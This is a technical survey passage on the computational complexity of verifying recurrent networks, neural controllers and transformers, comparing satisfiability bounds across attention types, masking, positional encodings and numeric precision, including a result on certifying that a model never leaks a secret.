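In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues determine how the difficulty depends on the step limit T. Their block has width 4 and maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four such numbers, with no new input between steps. They ask whether some state in a starting region reaches a target region within T steps. The middle column of the table gives their results, which hold even if both regions are boxes. The last column gives the results for a single known starting state, which follow from the same simulation.

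| Limit on steps | Some state in a region | One given state |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Binary | NEXP-complete | EXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The hardness results come from a block that simulates a Turing machine with four registers:

- $x_1$ holds the tape to the left of the head.
- $x_2$ holds the machine's current state, followed by the rest of the tape.
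- $x_3$ is scratch space.
- $x_4$ is a flag that starts at 0 and rises when the block meets an invalid digit.

The starting region fixes the machine's initial state and leaves the tape free, while the target region requires the accepting state and a flag of 0. A suitable starting point therefore exists if and only if the machine accepts some tape.

Three registers are enough to simulate the machine on valid encodings. But most points in a box are not valid encodings, and on those the three-register block computes something unrelated to the machine. One of these points might end up in the target region even though the machine accepts no tape, and the answer to the query would then be a false "yes". As in the feedforward construction, the block can't first move these points to nearby valid encodings.

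It can, however, detect invalid points. Before each machine step, the block computes an error that is 0 if the leading tape digits are 1 or 3 and the machine's state is valid, and positive otherwise. The flag then becomes the larger of its old value and this error. For example, $x_1 = 1/8$ is 0.02 in base 4. Its first digit is 0, so the error is 1/2 and the flag rises to 1/2. Since the flag never falls, this point can never reach the target.

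Digits further down the tape come to the front only when the head reaches them. An invalid digit that the head never reaches does not need to be checked, because replacing it with a valid one would not change the run. One block of fixed size can therefore check tapes of any length, whereas the feedforward test for narrow networks needs a copy of its gadget for each digit.

T applications of N compute the same function as a feedforward network made of T copies of N in sequence. If T is written in unary, this unrolled network is at most polynomially larger than the query, so the problem is in NP, like other ReLU queries. If T is written in binary, the unrolled network and its activation patterns can be exponentially larger than the query. The complexity rises from NP to NEXP because binary notation can make the query much shorter than the computation it describes. Relative to the size of the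 unrolled network, the problem is still in NP. If the number of applications has no limit, unrolling does not produce a finite network.

The columns differ because of the free starting state. If the starting state is known, a verifier can run the network, which takes exponential time when the limit is written in binary. If it is free, the verifier also has to find a number whose digits may encode an exponentially long tape.

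In a neural ODE, a network gives the rate at which the state changes. The results in the middle column also hold for neural ODEs with five numbers in the state, once software has divided time into discrete steps. The width-6 theorem for smooth activations with a tolerance also covers a step limit written in unary, but Bournez and colleagues leave the binary case open.

All the hardness proofs for long runs depend on exact arithmetic. Each move of the head multiplies part of the state by 4, so an error of $10^{-15}$ grows to about 1 within 25 moves.

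### Fixed precision

A state with D values of k bits each can take at most

$$2^{kD}$$

different forms. For 100 values of 8 bits this is $2^{800}$, or about $7 \times 10^{240}$. That is far too many to list, but it is finite, and this makes satisfiability decidable. If an accepted sequence brings the network into the same state twice, one can cut out the part in between, and the network accepts the shorter sequence as well. A search therefore never has to go beyond length $2^{kD}$. Bollig sets a similar case as an exercise: satisfiability is decidable if the state neurons use a step function, whose only outputs are 0 and 1.

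The Turing machine simulation fails with 8-bit numbers because each holds only four base-4 digits. Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a proof by Korsky and colleagues that finite-precision ReLU recurrent networks are equivalent to finite automata.

A verifier does not have to store all the states. It can guess the sequence one symbol at a time, remembering only the current state and the number of steps so far, which takes about 800 bits each in the example. Polynomial memory is enough as long as the verifier can compute the next state within it, as it can for ordinary layers. Walter Savitch proved that a program can replace such guessing by a systematic search that needs at most about the square of the memory. Satisfiability is therefore in PSPACE. (If the query gives k separately as a binary number, a single state can be exponentially long, and the argument yields only EXPSPACE.)

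The matching lower bound follows from a theorem by Dexter Kozen. He proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether several finite automata all accept some common word. A recurrent network can run all the automata at once:

1. For each state q of each automaton and each letter a, one neuron is 1 if the automaton has just read a and is now in q, and 0 otherwise.
2. To update this neuron, the network computes relu(s + $x_a$ − 1), the switch from the domino proof. Here s is 1 if reading a would take the automaton from its current state to q, and 0 otherwise.
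3. The output starts at 1 and subtracts 1 for every automaton that is not in an accepting state. It is positive only if all of them accept.

Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for fixed-precision recurrent networks. With saturating arithmetic, three bits per value are enough for PSPACE-hardness, so reducing precision this far does not make the worst case easy.

Exhaustive search can verify a recurrent network with a small state if each value has few bits. The width-4 blocks that are so hard to verify in exact arithmetic have at most $2^{32}$ states, or about 4.3 billion, when each value has 8 bits. A computer can calculate the successor of every state and search for a path from the starting region to the target. This works even if the block has many wide layers, because only the values it carries from one step to the next count toward the state. With 16 bits per value there are up to $2^{64}$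 states, which is too many for this method.

Satisfiability is also undecidable for ReLU recurrent networks whose precision grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a proof by Weiss and colleagues that these networks can simulate counter machines, which can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 and test whether it is zero. Two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine, although very slowly. If the network performs one operation per symbol, no counter exceeds n after n symbols, so each counter fits into about $\log_2 n$ bits. The network can test whether a counter c is zero by computing relu(1 − c), which is 1 for c = 0 and 0 for every larger whole number.

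### A controller in a feedback loop

A neural controller reads the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and issues a command. The machine responds, and the controller reads the new state. If linear or piecewise linear equations describe the machine and the controller uses ReLU, the two together form a ReLU block. Applying the block once corresponds to one control step.

Suppose that x is a machine's deviation from its target position, and that the deviation grows by half at each step if nothing corrects it. The controller pushes back with a force equal to the deviation, but never more than 1:

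$$x_{k+1} = 1.5\,x_k - \mathrm{clip}(x_k), \qquad \mathrm{clip}(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x+1) - \mathrm{relu}(x-1) - 1.$$

A deviation above 3 in either direction is a crash. From x = 1.9 the next value is 1.85, and the machine slowly returns to its target. At x = 2 it stays put. From x = 2.001 it drifts away and crashes at step 18. For starting states between −2.001 and 2.001, a verifier that checks only 17 steps will correctly report that no crash occurs within them.

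Raising the limit makes the unrolled network longer. A controller with 300 ReLU neurons that acts ten times a second takes 600 steps in a minute, so the unrolled network has 180,000 neurons, not counting any in the model of the machine. Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe an earlier method that unrolls recurrent controllers in linear environments this way. The method is complete only for properties that concern a bounded number of steps.

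Proving safety for all time requires a different method, usually an invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and no crash states, and that no single step can leave. In the example, the interval from −1.9 to 1.9 is an invariant because one step maps it to the interval from −1.85 to 1.85. Checking this takes two feedforward queries on one copy of the block, one for each end of the interval, and proves that every start in the interval is safe forever.

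Some safe loops have no invariant that can be described by finitely many linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". If every safe loop had one, a program could search for invariants and for crashes in parallel, and one of the two searches would always succeed. The program would then decide whether any given loop is safe, a problem that Bournez and colleagues prove undecidable.

Fixed precision does not remove this difficulty, because a chip rounds the controller's values but not the machine's physical position. The finite-state argument therefore covers only the controller, or a computer simulation of the whole loop. However, the undecidability proof requires a machine that preserves unlimited digits of its position, and even a slight vibration would destroy them.

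Bournez and colleagues conjecture that the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases disappear if no step can move two states further apart. Their conjecture concerns loops without outside input. It would fail for loops that receive one of several signals at each step, because satisfiability is undecidable for the domino updates even though they bring any two states closer together.

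## Transformers computing with unbounded precision

Satisfiability is undecidable for transformers because the input sequence can contain the steps of a computation, or the solution of an equation, and a few layers are enough to check it. A recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine by repeating its block for as long as the sequence lasts, but a transformer can't run a long computation this way because it has a fixed number of layers regardless of the input's length.

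### Attention

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the sequence, and each layer updates all the vectors at once. To update position i, an attention head computes a score for every position j, usually the dot product of a linear function of $x_i$ (the query) and a linear function of $x_j$ (the key). The head turns the scores into weights that add to 1 and takes the weighted average of the vectors. A small ReLU network then combines this average with $x_i$. A layer can have several heads in parallel. In the models below, the vector at the last position determines whether the transformer accepts.

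Real transformers compute the weights with softmax:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}}.$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 2 and 0 into weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Its exponentials are awkward to analyse, so theorists often use average-hard attention instead, which divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. Here the weights would be 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Unique-hard attention gives all the weight to one of the tied positions. If all n scores are equal, softmax and average-hard attention both give every position the weight 1/n. This case is called uniform attention. A hardness proof that uses only uniform attention therefore applies to both softmax and average-hard transformers.

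Attention by itself does not use the order of the tokens. Lin and Barcelo (2025) note in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* that a transformer without order information accepts either every reordering of a sequence or none. Transformers commonly get this information from positional encodings or causal masking. A positional encoding adds a position-dependent vector to each token's vector. Causal masking, which language models use, lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

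### Checking a tiling

The undecidability proof by Sälzer and colleagues uses encoders, which read the whole input and give a single answer. These encoders use average-hard attention and pass each attention score through a small ReLU network. Their positional encoding is unusually rich because it includes both the position p and the sum T(p) = 0 + 1 + … + p.

The proof starts from a tiling problem. Given a finite set of tile types, the task is to build a triangle with one tile in the top row, two in the next, and so on. The problem specifies which pairs of tiles may be placed side by side, which pairs may be placed one above the other, and which tiles must come first and last. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether such a triangle exists, because the rows can describe the successive steps of a Turing machine, with one more tape cell in each row.

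The transformer reads the triangle row by row as a single sequence. With positions and rows numbered from 0, row r starts at position T(r), so row 3 occupies positions 6 to 9. To compare a tile with the one below it, the transformer has to work out its row and column. Sälzer and colleagues use two layers for this. A simple score shows why attention can do it:

$$-\left|\,p - T(j) - \tfrac{j}{2}\,\right|.$$

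The middle of row j is T(j) + j/2, so the score is highest at the position j that is the row of tile p. The middles of rows 2, 3 and 4 are 4, 7.5 and 12, so for p = 7 the head selects position 3. Tile 7 is therefore in row 3, and its column is 7 − T(3) = 1.

In the third layer, three heads fetch the previous tile, the next tile and the tile below, at position p + r + 1 (here 11). A ReLU network compares each pair with the lists. The fourth layer collects the results at the last position with a uniform average, which is enough because one error among n tiles raises the average from 0 to 1/n. The transformer accepts exactly the sequences that are correct tilings, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also solve the tiling problem.

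The numbers in this computation grow at most polynomially with the length (for a million tiles, T(p) stays below $2^{39}$), so the theorem also holds at log precision. The same construction gives the hardness results for bounded length, because finding a tiling with a given number of rows is NP-complete if that number is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary.

One could object that the results depend heavily on the positional encoding. Practical encodings are often periodic and don't include T(p). Softmax also never gives a single position all the weight, and Sälzer and colleagues left open whether their results extend to it.

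### Solving equations with token counts

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) answers that objection by proving that satisfiability is undecidable for softmax transformers with two layers, one head per layer, and no positional encoding or masking. These transformers cannot detect the order of tokens, so they can only use how often each token occurs. The proof uses these counts as the unknowns of a polynomial equation.

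For the equation x² = 2y² + 1, for example, the input consists of x copies of the token a and y copies of the token b, followed by an end marker. When x = 3 and y = 2, the input has N = 6 positions. Each position starts with a vector that has a 1 in the coordinate for its token and 0 in the others.

1. The first layer averages these vectors uniformly. Every position now has the token frequencies: 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for the end marker.
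2. The ReLU network computes relu(f − (1 − v)) at each position, where f is the frequency of a, and v is 1 if the position holds an a and 0 otherwise. The result is f at every a and 0 elsewhere.
3. The second layer averages again. Three of the six positions hold 1/2, so the average is 1/4, which is x²/N². The same steps for b and the end marker give y²/N² = 1/9 and 1/N² = 1/36.
4. The last ReLU network computes d = x²/N² − 2y²/N² − 1/N² and accepts if |d| is less than 1/N².

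In the example, d = 9/36 − 8/36 − 1/36 = 0, so the transformer accepts. For x = 2 and y = 2, d = −5/25, so it rejects. Since N²d is always an integer, |d| is below 1/N² only when d = 0. The transformer therefore accepts some sequence if and only if the equation has a solution in non-negative integers.

Step 3 computes products, because averaging a number f that appears at x of the N positions multiplies it by x/N. Each further layer could raise the degree by one, but two layers are enough for every polynomial if the input contains extra tokens. For example, y² + 2 = x³ can be replaced by two quadratic equations, u = x² and y² + 2 = ux, where u is a third unknown. The solution x = 3, y = 5 then becomes a sequence with three a's, five b's and nine c's, and the transformer checks both equations in parallel.

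Hilbert's tenth problem is to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this for every equation, so no algorithm can decide satisfiability for these transformers. Log precision is again enough, because the values are fractions whose denominators are powers of N.

Transformers can also learn nonlinear counting rules. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained softmax encoders without positional encodings to decide whether the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. After training on 500,000 sequences of up to 500 tokens, the encoders were at least 99% accurate on new sequences of the same lengths and at least 94% accurate on lengths from 501 to 1,000. The undecidability proof requires exact equality at every length, which is a much stronger condition.

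Satisfiability is decidable for transformers with only one layer of average-hard attention and still no information about token order. Such a transformer averages only once, so it can test only linear inequalities between token counts, such as "more a's than b's". Guessing which tokens occur and which ReLU neurons are on leaves a system of linear inequalities in whole numbers, so the problem is in NP.

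For one layer of softmax attention, the question was still open when this section's latest source on it appeared in September 2026.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) cites the softmax case as open and mentions no later solution. The inequalities are still linear in the counts, but their coefficients contain powers of e under softmax, so the argument for average-hard attention doesn't carry over directly.

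### Linear counting with masking

Verification can still be undecidable for transformers that compare counts only linearly, if they have access to the order of their input. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) studies C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs correspond to transformers with causal masking that use a fixed number of bits outside attention and logarithmically many in the input length inside it. At each position, a program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare weighted sums of such counts. For example, it can check that brackets are balanced and at most four deep by requiring that the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones is between 0 and 4 at every position and 0 at the end.

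Yang and colleagues prove that it is undecidable whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one sequence, even if counts are nested only two deep. The result carries over to two-layer transformers. The proof again encodes Hilbert's tenth problem. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues show that C-RASP can express only linear conditions when token order is irrelevant, so the encoding must use token order to express the products in the polynomial equations.

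Yang and colleagues' theorem about C-RASP and the theorem about token counts do not imply each other. C-RASP has weaker arithmetic than the transformers in the token-count theorem, but its masking gives it information about order that they lack. Yang and colleagues call their theorem stronger than the earlier ones because C-RASP is more restricted, but for this comparison that is only partly true.

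Their theorem also limits what testing can prove. If someone could compute, from a program's size, a length L such that every non-empty program of that size accepts some sequence of length at most L, they could decide satisfiability by trying all sequences up to that length. The theorem rules this out, so no such bound is computable. Unless the network is restricted further, finding that it accepts no short sequence therefore doesn't show that it accepts no longer one.

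### Bounded length and finite arithmetic

Deployed models have a maximum input length, which makes satisfiability decidable. Feng and Stiller prove that, with this limit, certifying that a language model never reveals a secret on any permitted prompt is coNP-complete. This holds even for a transformer with two causal attention layers, one head in each, and no feedforward part. The vocabulary is fixed, and the parameters and arithmetic need only logarithmically many bits.

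The earlier proofs use ReLU to multiply or compare. Here the only nonlinearity inside the network is attention, which divides by the sum of its unnormalised weights. The reduction starts from MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that at least K edges run between them. The prompt has one free bit per vertex, which encodes the vertex's group, and two fixed scratch tokens per pair of vertices.

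At the scratch tokens for an edge between u and v, the head gives each of the bits $x_u$ and $x_v$ an unnormalised weight of 1 if the bit is 0 and 2 if it is 1. Other vertices get almost no weight. Fixed tokens supply the rest, so that the total is almost exactly $3 + x_u + x_v$ at one scratch token and $4 + x_u + x_v$ at the other. With z = $x_u + x_v$, division by these totals makes it possible to build

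$$g(z) = -20 - \frac{300}{z+3} + \frac{480}{z+4}.$$

This function equals 0, 1 and 0 for z = 0, 1 and 2, so it is 1 exactly when the edge runs between the groups. The second layer counts these edges by averaging over the scratch tokens, and the model outputs the forbidden token if there are at least K. A graph with 20 vertices needs a prompt of 404 tokens and gives about a million permitted prompts. The distance between the output and the threshold shrinks only polynomially as the graph grows, so the hardness does not depend on distinguishing extremely close values.

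Feng and Stiller also identify easier cases. In the following table, the vocabulary is fixed, and the output depends directly on the final attention averages, with no feedforward layer after them.

| Architecture | Certifying that an output never occurs |
|---|---|
| One layer, one head | Polynomial time |
| One layer, two heads | coNP-complete |
| One layer, any fixed number of heads, with a sufficient margin | Polynomial time |
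| One layer, growing number of heads, even with such a margin | coNP-hard |
| Local layers with a combined window of logarithmic length, then one global head | Polynomial time |
| Two global layers, one head each | coNP-complete |

A sufficient margin is a promise that the largest possible output differs from the threshold by at least an inverse polynomial in the input size.

A single head is easy to verify because its output has the form β + A/B, where A and B are sums with one term for each position and B is positive. The output is positive exactly when A + βB is. This is also a sum over positions, so choosing the best token at each position separately maximizes it. With two heads, clearing the denominators multiplies sums together, and the best token at one position then depends on the tokens at the others. The hardness proof for two heads uses the problem of splitting a list of numbers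 into two halves with equal sums, and the margin in this proof can be exponentially small.

Local layers, in which each position uses only a short window of earlier positions, can come before the global head without making certification intractable. If there are h such layers with windows of w tokens, each vector depends on at most R = 1 + h(w − 1) tokens. The algorithm scans the prompt, tracking the last R − 1 tokens. Its running time is exponential in R, so it is polynomial in the prompt length if R grows only logarithmically with that length. But the base of the exponential is the vocabulary size. Four layers with three-token windows give R = 9, which means 512 possible windows for a binary vocabulary but about $2 \times 10^{42}$ for one of 50,000 tokens.

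Certification is coNP-complete again if the window grows like any fixed root of the prompt length. For windows between logarithmic length and such a root, Feng and Stiller prove only a lower bound that assumes the exponential time hypothesis.

These results treat the weights as part of the problem, so they don't establish how hard it is to verify any particular trained model. When a transformer generates text, it can use the tokens it writes as working memory, and verification can then be hard even for a fixed model. Feng and Stiller construct a fixed transformer with average-hard attention for which it is coNP-complete to certify that no continuation of a given prompt prefix leads to a leak within a given number of generated tokens. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that softmax transformers can carry out any computation if the number of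 generated tokens is unlimited. It is then undecidable whether such a model ever accepts even a single given input.

### What each feature contributes

For transformers with two layers, averaging attention and a fixed vocabulary, satisfiability depends on length and order as follows.

| | Length limit in unary | No length limit |
|---|---|---|
| No information about order | Polynomial time | Undecidable |
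| Positional encoding and masking | NP-complete | Undecidable |

The upper-left entry holds because only the token counts matter. With three tokens and at most 1,000 positions, there are more than $3^{1000}$ sequences but only about 168 million combinations of counts, and a program can try every combination. Without the length limit, the problem is undecidable even for a fixed vocabulary, because the same transformers can encode Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable even for a fixed number of unknowns.

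Positional encoding and masking are not necessary for undecidability. The tiling proof uses a rich encoding to check a computation directly, but the counting proof establishes undecidability without it. Positional encoding and masking matter when the input length is bounded, because with them the number of distinguishable inputs is exponential rather than polynomial.

The arithmetic comes from averaging, which produces exact frequencies and, when repeated, multiplies them. With unique-hard attention, which copies from one position instead of averaging, satisfiability is decidable at any depth, even with masking.

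Depth matters because one average gives only linear conditions on the counts, while a second average gives products. Two layers are enough for undecidability. When the length is bounded, adding either a second layer or a second head in the same layer makes certification hard.

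## Transformers computing with fixed precision

Satisfiability is decidable for transformers in which every number has a fixed number of bits, even with averaging attention. But it is much harder than the verification query for quantised feedforward networks, which is NP-complete. Sälzer and colleagues prove that satisfiability is in NEXP for fixed-precision transformers with periodic positional encodings, and NEXP-hard if the encodings can be arbitrary. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, prove that satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique-hard attention and masking. These results are compatible because the transformers differ in their attention and in how they represent order.

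### Shortening a long input

The transformers of Sälzer and colleagues use softmax or average-hard attention over the whole input, without masking. A periodic encoding repeats after p positions. For such transformers, any accepted input can be cut down to one of at most exponential length:

1. Divide the input into blocks of p tokens. Removing whole blocks does not change the positional encodings of the remaining tokens.
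2. Keep at least one block of every kind that occurs, so that no highest-scoring vector disappears.
3. Go through the other blocks from left to right and record what each attention computation has accumulated so far. Rounding leaves finitely many possible records, so in a long enough stretch some record occurs twice. Delete the part in between, as with repeated states in a recurrent network.

A nondeterministic program can therefore guess an input of exponential length and run the transformer on it, which puts satisfiability in NEXP. The bound on the length is too large for an actual search. Sälzer and colleagues define a transformer's size s as the sum of its token types, layers, heads per layer, vector coordinates, bits per value and the period p. Their proof keeps up to $2^{s^6}$ blocks, which is $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ for s = 10.

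The argument requires that there is no masking. When there is no masking, all positions attend to the same input, so equal tokens at the same point of the period have equal vectors in every layer. With 100 token types and a period of 10, no layer contains more than 1,000 different vectors. Under causal masking, each token attends to a different part of the input, and a single layer can contain exponentially many different vectors. The same counting argument gives only a doubly exponential limit on the length.

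The hardness proof reuses the triangular tiling from the undecidability proof but gives the number of rows n in binary. The transformer must reject inputs that are too long, so it must recognise the position just after the last tile, at about n²/2. A periodic encoding would need a period of that length, which is exponential in the number of digits of n and would make the transformer exponentially large. Sälzer and colleagues therefore allow arbitrary encodings and use one that counts positions until the number format saturates. About $6\log_2 n$ bits are enough. This leaves periodic encodings without a matching lower bound and arbitrary encodings without a matching upper bound.

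### Unique-hard attention

A unique-hard attention head copies the vector from the highest-scoring position it can attend to. If several positions tie, a fixed rule picks the leftmost or the rightmost. Bergsträßer and colleagues use no positional encoding, so information about order comes only from the tie-breaking rule and from strict masking, which lets a position attend only to earlier positions or only to later ones, and never to itself.

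Suppose an attention head can attend only to earlier positions and breaks ties by choosing the rightmost. If all scores are equal, it attends to the position immediately before the current one. If the separator # scores 1 and every other token scores 0, it attends to the most recent separator. A small transformer can use such heads to check a long count.

### A counter in the input

Bergsträßer and colleagues give an example with four-bit numbers. The transformer accepts only inputs of the form

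$$0000\,a\,\#\;0001\,b\,\#\;0010\,a\,\#\;\dots\;1111\,b\,\#$$

where each block contains a number, a letter and a separator. There are 16 blocks of six symbols, so every accepted input has exactly 96 symbols. The transformer checks the input as follows:

1. Each separator collects the four bits of its block. One layer fetches the most recent bit, and each further layer fetches the bit before that.
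2. Each separator attends to the previous separator and compares the two numbers. The number has risen by 1 if all the 1s at its right end have turned into 0s, the 0 before them has turned into a 1, and the other bits are unchanged, as in the step from 1011 to 1100.
3. Each letter attends to the previous letter and checks that the pair is allowed. For example, the rules may allow only b after a.
4. Further checks ensure that the blocks have the right format and that the count starts at 0000 and ends at 1111.
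5. The last position searches for a failed check and accepts if there is none.

With N-bit numbers, every accepted input has $(N+2)\cdot 2^N$ symbols, about 23 million for N = 20, while the transformer's size grows only polynomially with N. A recurrent network can also count this far by keeping the 20 bits in its state.

### Stacking rows

The transformer can do much more if the counter can restart at zero. Each pass through the numbers then forms one row of a table with $2^N$ columns and any number of rows, whose cells are the letters. To compare a cell with the one above it, the transformer has to find the same column in the previous row, which is $2^N$ blocks back.

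One attention head is enough for this. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the bits of the current block's number and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ those of an earlier block. The score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[x_k y_k + (1-x_k)(1-y_k)\right],$$

with a penalty for positions that are not separators. Each bracket is 1 if the two bits agree and 0 if they differ, so the score reaches N exactly when the two blocks are in the same column. All earlier rows tie, and the rightmost of the tied positions is in the row directly above.

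The transformer can now enforce rules for horizontal and vertical neighbours, which is enough to check the run of a Turing machine with exponentially many memory cells. Each row holds the machine's memory after one more step. Deciding whether a table with $2^N$ columns can satisfy such rules is EXPSPACE-complete, so satisfiability is EXPSPACE-hard.

Even simple rules force extremely long inputs. Suppose each row holds a number with $2^N$ bits, one per cell. The first row must be all zeros, the last must be all ones, and each row after the first must be 1 more than the row above, so the input needs $2^{2^N}$ rows. If each cell also holds a carry, the transformer can check the addition cell by cell.

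| N | Cells per row | Symbols per row | Rows | Length of the shortest accepted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 40 | 256 | 10,240 |
| 4 | 16 | 96 | 65,536 | 6,291,456 |
| 5 | 32 | 224 | about 4.3 billion | about 960 billion |

The length is more than $2^{2^N}$, which is doubly exponential in N. Bergsträßer and colleagues obtain the same growth from a Turing machine that counts in this way on its tape. Reducing the precision hardly helps, because the attention scores are only counts of agreeing bits. For N = 20, six bits per value are enough. Limiting the input length does help, since satisfiability is in NP if the limit is written in unary.

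### Translation into temporal logic

To prove the upper bound, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate the transformer into linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas express conditions on a position in a sequence, such as "the symbol *a* occurs earlier" or "every symbol since the last # is a bit".

The translation works layer by layer. For each layer and each vector v that the layer can output, it builds a formula that is true at exactly the positions where the output is v. Before the first layer, this formula just lists the tokens whose embedding is v. Take an attention layer with only earlier positions visible and ties going to the rightmost. Its formula for v is true at a position if, for some vectors u and a that the layer combines into v,

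- the position's own vector was u,
- some earlier position had the vector a,
- all positions between the two had vectors with lower scores than a,
- no position before the one with a had a vector with a higher score.

The formula for the whole transformer combines the formulas of all accepting output vectors. There can be exponentially many of these vectors, so the combined formula can be exponentially long. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that the satisfiability of an LTL formula can be decided using memory polynomial in the formula's length. For an exponentially long formula, this is exponential memory, so the original problem is in EXPSPACE. An earlier translation produced formulas of doubly exponential length, which are too long to prove this bound with the same argument.

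### Selecting and averaging

The EXPSPACE upper bound also holds if all weights are exact fractions and the transformer never rounds, because copying a vector from one position never produces long numbers. For averaging transformers, however, satisfiability is undecidable in exact arithmetic.

Suppose that all weights and embeddings are multiples of 1/6. After one attention layer the values are multiples of 1/36, and after two they are multiples of 1/216, however long the input is. The numerators also gain only a limited number of bits per layer. Computing a score multiplies values, which can roughly double the number of bits, but the layer uses the score only to choose a position. Every value a layer passes on therefore has polynomially many bits, and the translation into logic has to cover only finitely many vectors.

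Averaging divides by the number of positions, so a uniform average over 1,001 positions can produce multiples of 1/1,001. There is no limit to the number of different values that averaging can produce, and the undecidability proofs use these fractions to store counts. Fixed precision rounds these fractions away. Moving to exact arithmetic therefore makes the problem undecidable when attention averages, but the problem stays within EXPSPACE when attention selects a single position.

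This also depends on not having a positional encoding that gives every position its own vector. Lin and Barcelo estimate that with such an encoding, an input of length $n$ can produce about $n$ different vectors at the start, $n^2$ after one layer and $n^4$ after two.

### Masking and tie-breaking

The column check needs a head that finds the nearest match. Such a head either attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties to the right, or attends only to later positions and breaks ties to the left. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that satisfiability is EXPSPACE-hard even if every layer uses the same pairing of mask and tie-breaking rule.

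With the opposite pairings, the head finds the farthest match. In the table above, the column check would always return the first row instead of the previous one. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unique Hard Attention* that such a head cannot reliably read even the preceding position. If all scores are equal, it always returns the first position of the input. Heads that find the nearest match are strictly more powerful, because they can also find the farthest one in two steps. The first step marks every position that has a match before it, and the second looks for an unmarked match.

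If all heads find the farthest match, the translation into LTL needs only one temporal operator, "at some earlier position" (or "at some later position"). Satisfiability for such formulas is NP-complete, but the translated formula is exponentially long, so satisfiability for these transformers is in NEXP. Bergsträßer and colleagues give no matching lower bound. Nobody has proved that NEXP and EXPSPACE differ, so changing the tie-breaking rule may not make the problem easier.

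### Softmax attention with rounding

Softmax attention spreads its weight over many positions, so it has no tie-breaking rule, but at fixed precision it behaves like unique-hard attention that finds the farthest match. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with strict causal masking, no positional encoding and a fixed number of bits everywhere recognise exactly the languages (sets of sequences) that LTL can describe with only the operator "at some earlier position". The same is true of average-hard attention at fixed precision.

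Rounding limits how many positions a softmax head can use. If the smallest positive number is 1/256 and results round to the nearest number, a uniform average over more than 512 positions gives each a weight of zero. A head that searches for an earlier separator # therefore fails to detect any when there are too many. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer that attends only to the separators where the first layer's search succeeded, which are few enough that their weights do not round to zero.

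Other tasks become impossible, such as checking that brackets are balanced and nested at most a fixed number deep, which these transformers could do with logarithmically many bits inside attention. Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on a range of formal languages. The transformers reached 100% accuracy on longer inputs for the languages they can recognize in theory, but kept making errors on the others whatever the learning rate or random seed. Jerad and colleagues suggest that being unable to find the nearest match may also explain why transformers struggle with tasks that require recalling the most recently written symbol.

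Yang and colleagues prove that if a transformer of this kind accepts any input, it accepts one of at most exponential length. Satisfiability is therefore in NEXP, because a nondeterministic algorithm can guess such an input and run the transformer on it. The length bound cannot be much lower, since a single layer with p bits per value can accept exactly the inputs that contain at least $2^p$ copies of the letter a.

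The following table compares the definitions behind these results.

| Attention | Visible positions | Positional encoding | Precision | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax or average-hard | All | Periodic | Fixed | In NEXP |
| Softmax or average-hard | All | Arbitrary | Fixed | Decidable, NEXP-hard |
| Softmax | Earlier | None | Fixed | In NEXP |
| Softmax | Earlier | None | Fixed, but logarithmic inside attention | Undecidable |
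| Unique-hard, nearest match | Earlier or later | None | Fixed or exact | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unique-hard, farthest match | Earlier or later | None | Fixed or exact | In NEXP |

The two rows for softmax with causal masking differ only in whether the transformer rounds inside attention. All the fixed-precision results also assume a fixed order of additions.

The EXPSPACE-hardness proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues needs heads that find the nearest match, so their abstract is too broad in presenting EXPSPACE-completeness as a result about transformers in general. Fixed-precision softmax with causal masking and no positional encoding cannot find the nearest match. Many practical models, however, have ways of favouring nearby tokens. Jerad and colleagues note that positional encodings such as ALiBi, which lowers the scores of distant tokens, help approximate the nearest match. Other models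 include local heads that attend only to the last k tokens. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) shows that such heads correspond to a different temporal operator, which reaches back at most k positions. The NEXP bound for softmax does not cover models with these additions.

### Small transformers and large automata

Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for fixed-precision recurrent networks. It is EXPSPACE-hard for transformers with unique-hard attention and nearest matches, which are therefore harder to verify, since EXPSPACE is provably larger than PSPACE. Yet these transformers recognise fewer languages. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) shows that they are limited to the star-free languages, which are only some of the languages that finite automata recognise. For example, a two-state automaton can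 check whether the number of a's is even, and so can a small recurrent network, but no masked unique-hard transformer can.

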